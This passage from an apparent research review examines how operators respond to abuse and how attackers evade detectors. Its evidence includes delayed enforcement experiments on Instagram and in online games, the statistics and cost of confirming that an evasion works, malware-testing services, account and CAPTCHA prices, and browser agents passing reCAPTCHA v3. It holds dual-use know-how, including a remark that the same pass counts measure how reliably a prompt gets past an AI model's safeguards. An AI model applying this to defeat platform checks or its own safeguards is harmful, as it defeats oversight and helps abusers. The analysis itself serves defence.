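The defence in the experiment limited activity on the few networks from which the services operated. On networks that ordinary people also used, the researchers set the limit at the 99th percentile of ordinary accounts' daily likes and follows, so at most 1% of those accounts would exceed it. On networks that carried only the services' traffic, they set it much lower, at the 25th percentile of daily activity. They fixed the limits at the start so the services couldn't shift them by changing their own behaviour.

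The researchers then divided Instagram accounts into ten groups of equal size. In one group, Instagram immediately blocked every like or follow above the limit. In another, it allowed follows above the limit but removed them a day later. It had no way to do this for likes. A third group served as a control and got no response. The experiment ran for six weeks in 2017 and affected at most 20% of each service's customers.

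When Instagram blocked follows, all the services reacted immediately. They cut each affected account's activity to just below the limit and kept probing for it. The researchers think the reaction was automatic because it was so quick and regular, and they found openly available code for one of the services that included a check for blocks. None of the services reacted when Instagram removed follows after a delay instead. The same number of follows lasted either way, since both measures cut an account back to the limit.

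The result for likes was different. Only Hublaagram, which earned most of its money from likes, reacted to the blocking, and it took about three weeks to do so. The researchers suggest that it first had to write code to detect blocked likes. Even an immediate answer is therefore of little use to an attacker who cannot detect it, and a beginner with a simple script may be in that position for some time.

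The services might not have noticed the delayed removal because it affected so few customers, so the researchers ran a two-week trial on 90% of the services' accounts, keeping the same control group. In the first week Instagram removed follows after a day, and again the services didn't react. In the second week it blocked follows instead, and Boostgram, whose behaviour the researchers present as typical, cut its follows back to the limit.

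### What the services did next

Instagram left the measures in place for some months, blocking likes and removing follows after a day. All the services eventually adapted successfully by moving their likes to other networks, where the limit didn't apply, and one of them spread its traffic across a large set of proxies. But after a few months Hublaagram could no longer deliver likes reliably, and it stopped taking payments by listing everything it sold as "out of stock". Instalex and Instazood, meanwhile, moved their follows back to the original network, where Instagram kept removing them.

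DeKoven and colleagues conclude that a response lasts longest when it doesn't visibly damage the abuser's business. This is a problem for deterring attackers with delay, because an attacker who doesn't know about a loss has no reason to adapt but also no reason to stop. Hublaagram, the only service that quit selling, did so after open blocking of its main product. That is one business, with no comparison group for the months in question, and the researchers don't know whether its operators started again under another name. Still, it is some evidence for blocking openly, whereas the main result favors responses that abusers don't notice.

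The services may also have failed to react to delayed removal because it did some of them little harm. Boostgram, Instalex and Instazood sold follows from strangers, which they obtained by having the customer's account follow those strangers first. The strangers were notified immediately, and any who followed back the same day had already given the customer what they paid for. These services also offered to undo the customer's own follows afterwards, as Instagram's delayed removal did. Such unfollows made up 25% of the actions of Instalex and Instazood and 17% of Boostgram's. This doesn't explain Hublaagram, whose customers did lose follows they had received, but follows were a sideline there. The experiment can't show whether the services failed to notice the removals or noticed them and didn't mind.

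Other features of the experiment limit what it can show about attackers in general. Although the groups contained a great many accounts, only three businesses on one platform decided how to react. They were professional intermediaries, with code for spotting blocks and money for proxies. Their customers bore whatever loss there was, and a customer who is missing some followers may take weeks to complain or may never notice. Someone who attacks for their own benefit would feel the loss directly. A platform can also tolerate leaving an unwanted follow in place for a day, but a phishing message can do all its damage in the first hour.

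### Delayed bans in online games

Game companies face the same choice when they catch a cheater. Chavez, in *Vanguard x VALORANT*, explains that Riot can often identify a cheater at once but waits before banning the account, because an instant ban would let cheat developers "A/B test our detections". They would change the cheat, open a new account, see whether Riot banned it, and repeat until they knew what Riot was detecting. Koskinas, writing as mirageofpenguins in */dev*, put the price of a replacement League of Legends account at about $1.99. At that price, thirty rounds of testing cost about $60, which is little for someone who sells cheats, so Riot has to rely mostly on the delay to deter this testing.

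Delaying a ban hides its cause only for a time. Riot also plants hidden traps in its games, and according to mirageofpenguins each works only once, because people in cheating communities study every ban and soon find the cause. The author of a cheat with many buyers gets many observations at once, even if each is late. Delayed action works better when Riot combines it with open blocking and other obstacles. Mirageofpenguins also says that most cheat developers don't try to get past Riot's current system, and that most of those who do give up after a round or two. This is the company's own impression, though, and we can't tell from it how much of the effect comes from the delay.

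Chavez admits that during the delay, players lose matches and ranking to cheaters whom Riot has already caught, and says the company is working on a way to give the points back. Some of those players may also start cheating. *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (2020) estimates that cheaters in one game lasted four days on average before a ban, and finds that cheating spread to players who saw it or suffered from it. Each extra day before a ban would then lead some more players to cheat, a harm that the Instagram experiment didn't measure.

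Activision has tried both delaying bans and removing cheaters immediately. Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2022) describes how the company kept detected cheaters in the game to study them, then banned them, often in large waves. Meanwhile, it handicapped them, for example by making their opponents invisible or their bullets nearly harmless. Player reports of cheating fell while these measures were active, but the company couldn't say whether the handicaps or the bans were responsible. Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Modern Warfare III Progress Report* (2023) describes immediate removal as the usual response, with handicaps used occasionally. After cheaters spoiled the start of a ranked season, Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2024) said that the company was now issuing bans every hour.

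None of these companies has published a comparison of delayed and immediate bans on similar groups of players, and there appears to be no later controlled experiment on delayed enforcement in any other field. The closest thing to an experiment is Riot's winter holiday, when the company can't release updates and cheat developers face no new detections for a few weeks. Riot Games' *Vanguard hits new bans per second record* reports that cheaters multiplied during one such break and that their numbers fell back quickly afterwards. This supports the Facebook engineers' view that a slow defender gives the attacker a long Attack phase, but it doesn't show whether a delayed ban is worse than an immediate one.

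### Confirming that an evasion works

If a detector always gives the same answer to the same picture, an attacker may need to see a picture pass only once, because it will keep passing until the operator changes something. Validation takes more work when results vary, either because the detector is partly random or because the attacker will apply the same evasion method to many different inputs.

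If an evasion works with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.9, the chance of 29 straight passes is 4.7%, and it is lower still for a less reliable evasion. An attacker who sees 29 straight passes can therefore be 95% confident that the evasion works at least 90% of the time, though 28 would not quite be enough. The same confidence requires 5 straight passes for a success rate of at least 50%, and 299 for at least 99%.

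The number of tests an attacker needs depends on the consequences of failure. A spammer with plenty of cheap accounts can tolerate an evasion that fails half the time. Someone who will use a single verified account, or who fears arrest, has reason to want one that is much more reliable. The same test counts apply to a person checking whether a prompt reliably gets past an AI model's safeguards.

An attacker who follows the 29-pass rule will also discard most evasions with a true success rate of 95%, because each has about a three-in-four chance of failing at least one of the 29 tests. Allowing one failure raises the number of tests to 46.

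Attackers can save most of this effort by screening candidates with a brief test before testing them in full. For example, 5 of 100 candidate evasions might always pass, while the other 95 pass 30% of the time. As in the earlier examples, the attacker wants 29 passes in a row, the operator reports each result after a day, and an account lasts for seven flags. The figures are averages.

| How the attacker tests | Days | Tests | Flags | Accounts lost |
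|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 tests on every candidate at once | 1 | 2,900 | 1,929 | 276 |
| 5 tests each, then 24 more for the survivors | 2 | 626 | 336 | 48 |
| 1 test a day, dropping a candidate when it fails | 29 | 281 | 95 | 14 |

If answers arrived after a minute, the attacker would use the slowest method, finish in half an hour and lose 14 accounts. A one-day delay forces a choice between waiting a month and losing up to 20 times as many accounts. At a dollar per account, the slowest method costs 14 dollars and the quickest 276. A two-day method costs 48, so an attacker who waits one extra day avoids most of the added expense. The delay is a serious burden for a search in which every step depends on the last, but a fairly light one for validation.

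### Hidden and misleading answers

Hiding some catches makes validation harder, and screening can't fully undo this. Suppose the operator stops every attempt the detector catches but makes half of them look like successes. An evasion that works 90% of the time then appears to work 95% of the time, and the attacker needs a longer run of apparent successes to be sure that the true rate isn't below 90%. The table gives the number of consecutive apparent successes needed for 95% confidence if the operator hides catches at random and the attacker knows what fraction are hidden.

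| Share of catches hidden | To show it works at least 90% of the time | To show it works at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 5 |
| Half | 59 | 11 |
| Nine in ten | 299 | 59 |
| All | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Hiding half of the detections from an attacker only doubles the attacker's work. The operator gains much more by hiding nearly all of them, as Facebook did with suspected phishing messages. An attacker who doesn't know what share is hidden is even worse off, because they can't work out how likely it is that a run of apparent successes is real.

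Random errors in the answers are a weaker defence. Suppose the detector's visible answer is wrong 20% of the time, independently for each query. An attacker can send the same input five times and take the majority answer, which will be wrong less than 6% of the time. This multiplies the number of queries by five but doesn't stop the search. The operator can prevent this by always giving the same wrong answer to the same input, or by watching for repeats, as the memory-based systems in the previous section do. Rejecting some inputs that the detector passed also confuses an attacker, but it creates false positives for legitimate users.

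An attacker who suspects that a site is hiding their messages can open a second account and check whether a message arrives there. But an operator who could link the two accounts might let the second one see the hidden messages too. The attacker would then need an observer with no visible connection to the attack, which is harder to arrange than an ordinary second account. Some misleading responses are easy to notice without such a test. For example, cheaters in Call of Duty eventually realise that something is wrong when their bullets do no harm.

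Money is the only signal an operator can't fake. A phisher whose messages all appear to arrive will still notice that nobody is sending passwords. If 1 recipient in 1,000 normally falls for the message, about 3,000 messages without a victim give 95% confidence that something has changed. An attacker who sends millions of messages reaches that number almost immediately, while one who sends 100 a day needs a month of unpaid work. Hidden responses therefore put the heaviest burden on low-volume attackers, who are also the least able to bear it.

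Hidden responses also burden innocent users. Someone whose legitimate messages disappear without notice can't appeal, because they don't know it happened. DeKoven and colleagues learned of their few false positives partly from complaints, and a well-hidden response would produce fewer complaints even if it made just as many mistakes.

### Testing away from the target

An attacker who can test elsewhere avoids the flags, the delays and the misleading answers. Malware authors have been able to do this for years because anyone can buy antivirus programs. A testing service installs many of these programs, runs a customer's file through each one and reports which ones detect it. Legitimate services pass the files on to antivirus companies, while criminal services promise not to.

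The best-documented example is Scan4You, which ran from 2009. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* lists its prices as 15 cents per scan or $30 a month for 100,000 scans. Twenty-nine scans would cost $4.35 if bought individually, or use less than a cent's worth of the monthly subscription. All 2,900 tests in the quickest method above would fit within one month's subscription, with no lost accounts and no waiting, so validation at these prices would deter few attackers, if any.

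According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, one Scan4You customer tested malware that was later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from an American retailer. Another developed Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected over 11 million computers, and built in access to Scan4You so that Citadel users could run tests without visiting the service. Bursztein describes sellers who went further and offered a warranty that their disguised files would escape detection. A buyer with a warranty doesn't need to know how many tests make a reliable result, because the seller does the testing and bears the risk of failure.

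The most important limit on private testing is that the attacker needs a copy of the detector. Attackers cannot buy a copy of Instagram's limit on follows or Gmail's spam filter, so the services in the Instagram experiment had to probe Instagram itself. When a detector exists only on the operator's servers, an attacker can at best build a substitute, with the problems described earlier. Riot has moved part of its detection from players' computers to its own servers for this reason. Testing services also may not be private. Scan4You promised secrecy, but it checked customers' web addresses against Trend Micro's live reputation system, so Trend Micro could watch those checks.

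Closing testing services also makes validation harder, but the effect on attackers so far is unclear. Scan4You went offline in May 2017 after its two main operators were arrested. Trend Micro expected customers to move to the largest remaining competitor but saw no considerable growth in that service's checks of web addresses, and concluded that most of them had stopped using testing services altogether. If so, many customers didn't value the tests enough to look for a new supplier. But Trend Micro could see only the web-address checks, not the file scans that were the main business, so it may have missed some customers who moved. Those who did stop testing may also have kept spreading untested malware.

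A larger operation followed on 27 May 2025, when American authorities, working with the Dutch and Finnish police, seized four domains and a server that offered services for testing and disguising malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* describes the undercover purchases that preceded the seizure. The main target was AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls one of the largest services of its kind. The Dutch police also put up a fake login page to warn AVCheck's users, and had collected evidence on some of them. Users who move to a new service now have to consider that the police may be running it.

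eSentire's *Operation Endgame Disrupts AVCheck, Forces Threat Actors to Seek Alternatives* reports that some criminals still turned to other testing services after the seizure, at least one of which had already been advertising on a hacking forum. Switching seems to have been easy. But eSentire doesn't say how many people switched, and a company that watches active criminals will mostly see the ones who carried on. Its report is therefore compatible with Trend Micro's impression that many customers of the earlier service stopped.

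## Do accounts, CAPTCHAs and phone checks price out small attackers?

When an operator bans a throwaway account, the attacker loses only the cost of replacing it. Sites try to raise that cost by asking new users to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software) or confirm a phone number. Vendors sell ways to get past both, so their prices indicate how much a ban can cost an attacker.

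### What a replacement costs

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what vendors charge for a phone verification, the use of a number that can receive a site's confirmation code. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and photo ID rules apply. An evasion search that uses up 12 to 25 accounts would cost $1.20 to $2.50 at the UK price and $59 to $123 at the Japanese price.

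Most attackers can avoid the Japanese price. A Facebook account registered in one country can post about another, and few readers will notice. The country matters more on WhatsApp and Telegram, which show users' phone numbers, and verifications there cost about a dollar on average. In the month before national elections, prices rose by 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, probably because demand rose. A higher price therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a platform's checks have improved.

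List prices don't include the cost of failed attempts. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the gap came from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms have learned to block. If both vendors charged 26 cents for every attempt, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first and at most 29 cents from the second. Beginners who don't know which vendor to use may pay several times what an experienced buyer pays, but the amounts are still small. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial".

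These prices resemble those of a decade earlier. In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014) found phone-verified Google accounts on sale for $85 to $500 per thousand, or 8.5 to 50 cents each. That was 10 to 100 times the price of accounts without a verified phone. The comparison is loose because the 2014 figure is for a finished account, while the Cambridge figure covers only the phone check.

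The price of these accounts also fell by 30–40% during the study, while sellers were using free internet phone numbers. At one point, one solved CAPTCHA was enough for 25 accounts, so the phone check added almost nothing to the cost. Google then blocked some of these numbers and limited others to one account each. The price returned to its earlier level, but the sellers found other numbers and stayed in business.

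### How much abuse an account must get away with

CAPTCHAs are far cheaper to get past than phone checks. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) describes services that pay people to solve them. The price per thousand fell from about $10 in 2006 to as little as $1 in 2010.

Even the tenth of a cent it costs to have a CAPTCHA solved can matter to a spammer. Motoyama and colleagues use an estimate that each message advertising pharmaceuticals earned $0.00001. At that rate, a new email account had to send 100 messages to pay for its CAPTCHA, and the spammer lost money if the provider closed the account sooner. It would take 26,000 messages to pay for a 26-cent phone verification.

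The earnings estimate comes from one study of spam sent by hijacked computers. Motoyama and colleagues mention that delivery through webmail could sell for over 100 times as much. If the earnings were also 100 times as high, 260 messages would pay for the phone check.

By the same reasoning, a CAPTCHA alone may keep spammers off obscure blogs, where a posted link earns less than it costs to solve the CAPTCHA. On valuable sites, it removes the least efficient attackers and slightly reduces the others' profits.

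### One phone number, many accounts

A phone check costs an attacker less than it appears to if one number can confirm several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) show in *Identity Amortization* that sharing a resource across as many accounts as it allows saves money if it costs less per account than the cheapest resource for a single account.

The main example uses the 2013–14 prices from the Google study. A purchased code costs 14 cents and verifies one account, while a SIM card costs 14 to 42 cents and verifies five. CAPTCHA solving and email add about half a cent per account. Sixty accounts therefore cost $8.74 with codes, or $2.02 to $5.38 with 12 SIM cards. An operator who assumes that every account needs its own code overestimates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

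Maleki and colleagues then calculate who would pay for various changes, assuming that a SIM card costs 42 cents and that an honest user buys one code.

| Change | Extra cost to an attacker with 60 accounts | Extra cost to an honest user with one |
|---|---|---|
| One cent more per identity | $0.60 | $0.01 |
| One cent more per purchased code | $0 | $0.01 |
| One cent more per SIM card | $0.12 | $0 |
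| Limit of four accounts per number | $1.26 | $0 |
| Limit of three accounts per number | $3.36 | $0 |

Adding a cent to the price of each identity costs the attacker 60 times as much as an honest user, because the attacker has 60 identities. The attacker buys SIM cards instead of codes, so adding a cent to the price of a code has no effect. Limiting each SIM card to three accounts works best. A 42-cent card then costs 14 cents per account, the same as a code, so sharing a card among accounts no longer saves money and 60 accounts cost $8.74 again.

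The right limit on accounts per number depends on prices. If SIM cards cost 14 cents, only a limit of one would remove the saving, and that would inconvenience people with a good reason to keep two accounts. The current limit of five is also an assumption, based on how often abusers reused numbers, because Google doesn't publish the actual figure. If it were three, a 42-cent SIM card would already offer no saving.

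Real honest users seldom buy a code, because most already have a phone. The model's "honest user" is more like a small attacker who needs one extra account. A more expensive code would then hurt small attackers and spare large ones only if the small ones had to make their own accounts. The cheapest finished accounts in the Google study sold for 8.5 cents, while making one with a purchased code would cost 14.6 cents. Large sellers can pass on to buyers part of what they save by sharing.

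A limit also covers only the site that sets it. Anton Dek, the other leader of the Cambridge study, says that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover its cost from verifications for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from all the others. A phone check on a small site may therefore add little to attackers' costs, because customers attacking larger sites have already paid for the card.

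### Paying once and paying again

Most identity checks happen when someone opens an account. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Identity Creation*, note that an account which costs *K* to create and lasts for *T* periods costs *K*/*T* per period. A 26-cent account that survives for a year costs half a cent a week. If the operator bans each account after a week, the attacker pays 26 cents a week. Halving an account's lifetime raises the attacker's costs as much as doubling the price of a phone check, without adding any work for new users. Within a month, Google disabled 68% of the accounts that Thomas and colleagues had bought.

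A site can also require users to spend resources to keep an account active. *Beyond Identity Creation* sets a standard that keeping *s* identities active for *T* periods should take at least *sT*/*A* times what an honest user spends in one period, where *A* is the attacker's advantage from better hardware. A defence can miss this standard if attackers can reuse a resource from earlier periods, such as a phone number checked only once, or share one resource among many identities. A defence can also meet the standard but require very little of attackers. If each identity only has to send a digitally signed message every period, one laptop core can keep about 80,000 identities active.

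Computational puzzles, which make a user's computer do some work before the site accepts a request, can have the same weakness. Ordinary puzzles split easily into parts that run side by side, so specialised hardware can do the work of a thousand to ten million honest users' devices. The paper proposes a calculation whose steps must run one after another, which limits the advantage of a faster processor to a factor of 2 to 8, and that of a hypothetical purpose-built chip to about 28. Since everyone has to finish by the same deadline, an attacker with an eightfold advantage needs about 125 processors running at once to keep 1,000 identities active.

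Even so, the processor time costs less than a cent per identity per month, or under $10 for all 1,000. The puzzles limit how many identities an attacker can use at once, but they would price out almost nobody who can rent computers. Puzzles also can't deter attackers who use other people's machines. Maleki and colleagues cite Laurie and Clayton, who concluded that puzzles would not stop spam because any puzzle hard enough to deter a spammer with many hijacked computers would also burden legitimate senders. Puzzles most affect attackers with a single old laptop, and they affect honest users with old laptops just as much.

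### AI agents and established accounts

Many sites now use checks that score the browser and account in the background without showing the visitor a puzzle. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested several common defences on their own websites. They first hired seven CAPTCHA-solving services, which charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand solutions. All seven succeeded every time against reCAPTCHA v2, Google's older system, which can show a visible puzzle. Against reCAPTCHA v3, which only assigns a score, they succeeded 23% of the time on average. The best succeeded 63% of the time, and three never did.

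v3 is cheap to beat despite the low success rate. At $5 per thousand attempts, a service that succeeds 23% of the time costs about two cents per success. Failures matter more if the site also blocks the visitor after a few of them.

The researchers then tested AI agents that operate a web browser. Version 3 rejected the agents in every trial when they had no account or a new one. It accepted them every time they completed the login with an established consumer account with a history of ordinary use. Every completed login also passed in a further test with four language models and 100 attempts per set-up. The models were inexpensive and already old by 2026, so limited AI ability does not explain the rejections.

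Once an agent had the account, the check added no measurable cost to further attempts. Ousat and colleagues conclude that the defence had replaced a cost per attempt with the one-time cost of getting a trusted account. But they already had such an account, so they did not measure what getting one costs. The logins were also harmless visits to the researchers' own pages, so nobody had a reason to complain. An account used for fraud might lose its good standing, and the attacker would then have to bear the cost of a new one after every ban.

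Nearly everybody has one established account, their own. A small attacker can use it to pass a check based on account history once for free, but doing so risks an account that holds their email and perhaps their real name. A second established account is harder to get than a phone code. These checks may therefore discourage a cautious beginner more than prices suggest, although the experiment didn't test this.

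### How Facebook tests its challenges

The price of getting past a check doesn't show how many attackers it stops, but Facebook has measured this on real accounts. *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* (Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook can ask the owner of a suspected fake account to pass challenges such as a CAPTCHA or a phone confirmation. Deleting every suspected account would be too harsh because, with billions of users, even a detector that is right about 99% of the accounts it flags would affect hundreds of thousands of real people every day.

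To test a new challenge, Facebook gives it to one group of suspected accounts while another group gets the existing version. It then counts separately how many fake and how many real accounts get through, because a rise in the overall pass rate could mean that the challenge has become easier for real users, for attackers or for both.

Human reviewers can usually tell abusive accounts from benign ones, but they are slow. The researchers therefore trained a model on the reviewers' decisions. It uses each account's behavior after passing a check to class it as abusive, benign or too inactive to judge. In November 2018, 73% of the accounts it classed as abusive were abusive, and it found 61% of all abusive accounts. That is too inaccurate for banning people but good enough for comparing two groups. Facebook used such models in more than 120 experiments, which needed 20,000 human judgements instead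 of an estimated 70,000.

Kozlov and colleagues report much more about this measuring method than about the challenges, and don't say what share of fake accounts each challenge stopped. Many did get through, however. In August 2018, reviewers examined tens of thousands of accounts that had passed the challenges. Of those that an earlier rule had not identified as bots, 41% were abusive.

If 41% of the accounts that pass a challenge are abusive, the defence could be strong or weak, depending on how many of the challenged accounts were fake. Suppose 1,000 suspected accounts are challenged and 90% of the real users pass. If 900 of the accounts were fake, about 63 of them (7%) got through, but if only 500 were fake, about 313 of them (63%) did.

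After launching a change, Facebook kept a small group on the old version so it could continue comparing the two. The comparison revealed three cases in which attackers had adapted to a new feature. A test that lasts only a few weeks may therefore make a challenge look more effective than it will be later.

The researchers also suggest matching the challenge to the kind of attacker. A good CAPTCHA stops bots but not people who run fake accounts by hand. A tedious procedure may put those people off, though it may not deter bots. Many small attackers work by hand and solve CAPTCHAs themselves without paying anyone, so a challenge that takes half an hour might deter them more than one they could get past for a few cents.

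### Renting what one cannot build

Small attackers can avoid the fixed cost of CAPTCHA-solving software by hiring people to solve CAPTCHAs. Fixed costs should hit these attackers hardest, because they have fewer accounts or victims to spread them over. Motoyama and colleagues estimate that software for solving a new type of CAPTCHA might cost $10,000 to write, or $10 per account for someone who wants 1,000 accounts. That person could hire human solvers for a dollar in total. Even a solving service would need 20 million correct solutions before the software became cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand, and the CAPTCHA would probably change before then.

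Price evidently didn't stop many small attackers from buying these services. The owner of one told the researchers that it had thousands of customers, although 5 to 10 of them generated 75% of the traffic. The customer count doesn't include people who considered an attack and decided against it.

Some sellers handle the whole attack. Ten euros buys about 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on social media, according to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*. It also lists OpenAI among the platforms for which vendors sell phone verifications. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation 2020* describes a test in which researchers bought 337,768 fake engagements, nearly all of them views. Four weeks later, more than 98% of the total were still online, as were over 80% of the 14,566 engagements that weren't views. A customer of such a service doesn't need any accounts,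 and the seller bears the loss when a platform bans one, so stricter checks affect the customer only by raising the price.

Whether these checks deter an attacker therefore depends on how much the attacker earns per account, which may have little to do with the attacker's size. For example, a phone check that costs 26 cents hardly affects a fraudster who needs one account to cheat one victim out of $500. A spammer with a million accounts that earn 20 cents each is a larger operation, but would lose six cents on every account, or $60,000 in total, and would have to stop or find a cheaper method.

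Small attackers are at a disadvantage when they can't rent what they need or can't tell good sellers from bad ones. Governments can make renting harder by acting against the sellers. Russia banned third parties from registering accounts, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling Russian verifications, though vendors operating from Russia still sold verifications for other countries. In April 2025, the UK became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that produce these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge researchers suggest using their price index to see whether that law makes fake accounts more expensive.

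## How much effort do real attackers put into beating detectors?

Researchers usually assume that attackers search systematically for a way to evade the detector. In the most studied attacks, the attacker computes the detector's gradient or estimates it from queries. The gradient shows how each small change to the input would affect the detector's score, and the attacker makes the changes that lower the score fastest. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for real attackers who work this way and couldn't identify any.

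They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. This is weak evidence, because companies can't report evasions they miss and have little reason to report the ones they catch.

### A hundred altered phishing pages

The researchers then examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which compares the logos, layout and login forms of web pages with those of real sites. It classifies most pages automatically and sends the uncertain ones to human analysts. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain.

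Two of the researchers checked these pages by eye for ones that someone might have altered to fool the detector, stopping when they had found 100, after about 4,600 pages. The rest had confused the detector for ordinary reasons, such as a new logo missing from its training data. The table shows the tricks found in the 100 pages. The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one.

| Trick | Pages |
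|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Overlaid or repeated forms and images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

None of these tricks requires a gradient, and phishers have been distorting text for decades to stop software from reading it. But a blurred logo looks much the same whether the attacker guessed how to blur it or used gradients to compute the change. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

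The 100 pages hadn't fully evaded the detector, since analysts still checked them. Analysts would not have seen pages altered well enough for the detector to pass them confidently, or clumsy attempts that it blocked outright. About 1 in 46 uncertain pages looked altered, but we can't use this ratio to estimate how many phishers try to evade the detector or how many succeed.

There are other reasons to expect few gradient attacks on such systems. To learn this detector's verdict, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, open the phishing page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. Facebook's spam defences, which the same paper describes, have four layers that check in turn for automation, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and prohibited content. Researchers mostly attack classifiers like those in the last layer. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer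 was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders can't normally query detectors that look for break-ins in network traffic, so blind changes are more practical than gradients. It repeats an earlier finding of no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients against these detectors, but adds no new measurements of attackers.

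### Queries and working time

Query counts can be a misleading measure of effort, as a 2021 contest shows. Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that the pages evaded seven detectors but looked the same. For every query, the detectors returned a probability of phishing, which is much more feedback than most real attackers get. Four teams evaded every detector with every page, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they used.

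The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries and finished on the last day. One person came third with 608 queries in only 12 days. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, probably with automation and little human work. At the Google price used earlier, the winners' fees would have been about $14.50 lower than the fourth team's. The winners spent part of their 42 days waiting to see how others did, so the dates exaggerate the difference in work.

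The contest had no penalty for flagged queries. Where flagged queries lead to lost accounts, the winners' approach looks better, but it took expert knowledge of HTML, so a beginner may still prefer to lose accounts. Research on evasion provides little data for comparing those losses with the skilled work needed to avoid them. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

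Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argues that building a tool that produces many different attacks with nothing recognisable in common takes more resources than finding an evasion. He bet that Sophos would block most published evasion methods within hours if someone used them at scale.

### Why mass attackers reuse old exploits

The largest body of data on attackers' effort is about software exploits, not evasions of detectors. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program, called a vulnerability, to break into a computer. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) assumes that an exploit costs a lot to develop but almost nothing to keep using. The income from it shrinks as people install patches, so the attacker has to decide when to pay for a new one.

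Suppose an old exploit earns a cent a day from each of 60,000 machines and a new one would cost $20,000. If the new exploit works on the same software version, it mostly reaches machines the attacker can already enter, so it adds almost no income. If it opens up 10,000 machines running another version, it adds $100 a day and takes 200 days to pay for itself, even if nobody patches. The attacker therefore does best to wait until patches have closed most machines to the old exploit, when a replacement that regains 50,000 of them would pay for itself in 40 days.

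In the model, the best time to introduce a new exploit is:

*T* = (1/*δ*) × log[*C*/*r* − *δ*/(*λ* + *δ*) × *M*]

Here *C* is the cost of developing the exploit, *r* the revenue per machine and *M* the number of machines it adds. Patches remove vulnerable machines at rate *λ*, and *δ* measures how much less the attacker values later income. The attacker waits longer when the new exploit costs more to develop, and less time when it reaches more machines or earns more from each. Allodi and colleagues predict that mass attackers will use only one exploit per software version, prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and keep each exploit for at least about 100 days.

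They tested this on records from Symantec's security software on more than a million computers, covering up to three years. Each of their 2.3 million observations describes a pair of successive attacks and the time between them. The second attack most often targeted the same vulnerability as the first. A new vulnerability became the more likely target only after about 800 days, and about 20% of pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

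The prediction of one exploit per version held less consistently. It fitted browser plug-ins, but the results for server software were unclear. For Internet Explorer, second exploits for the same version were more common than the model predicts. A single pair of vulnerabilities caused this exception. The code for one was largely a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second exploit took almost no effort to develop, and the model allows for a second exploit in that case.

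The evidence that attackers prefer easy vulnerabilities is less direct. The model implies that an easy exploit needs fewer victims to cover its cost. In the data, the number of machines attacked was about 37% lower when the second vulnerability was easy to exploit, other things being equal. But all the factors together explained only about a tenth of the variation in that number.

Allodi and colleagues also consider whether attackers reuse exploits because few people can write new ones, or because the necessary parts and partners are hard to find. They think the active trade in exploits counts against a shortage of developers, but they can't rule out either explanation. The data contain only attacks that Symantec recognised, so a new exploit without a known signature would leave no record. This could make reuse look more common than it was.

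The model's main assumptions may not hold for detectors. Owners can take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable machines, whereas the operator of an online detector can update it for every user at once. An attacker may then have to replace an evasion every week, which would make upkeep a large part of the effort. As in the model, though, an attacker whose evasion still works probably has little reason to develop another.

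### Phishing emails that passed the filters of five companies

*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studies attacks that got past every automated defence. It uses data from five companies that together receive over 60 million emails a month. Commercial filters stop 17% of those emails, and employees report about 14,000 of the rest as suspicious each month. Between January and October 2024, analysts confirmed 5,181 of the reported emails as malicious.

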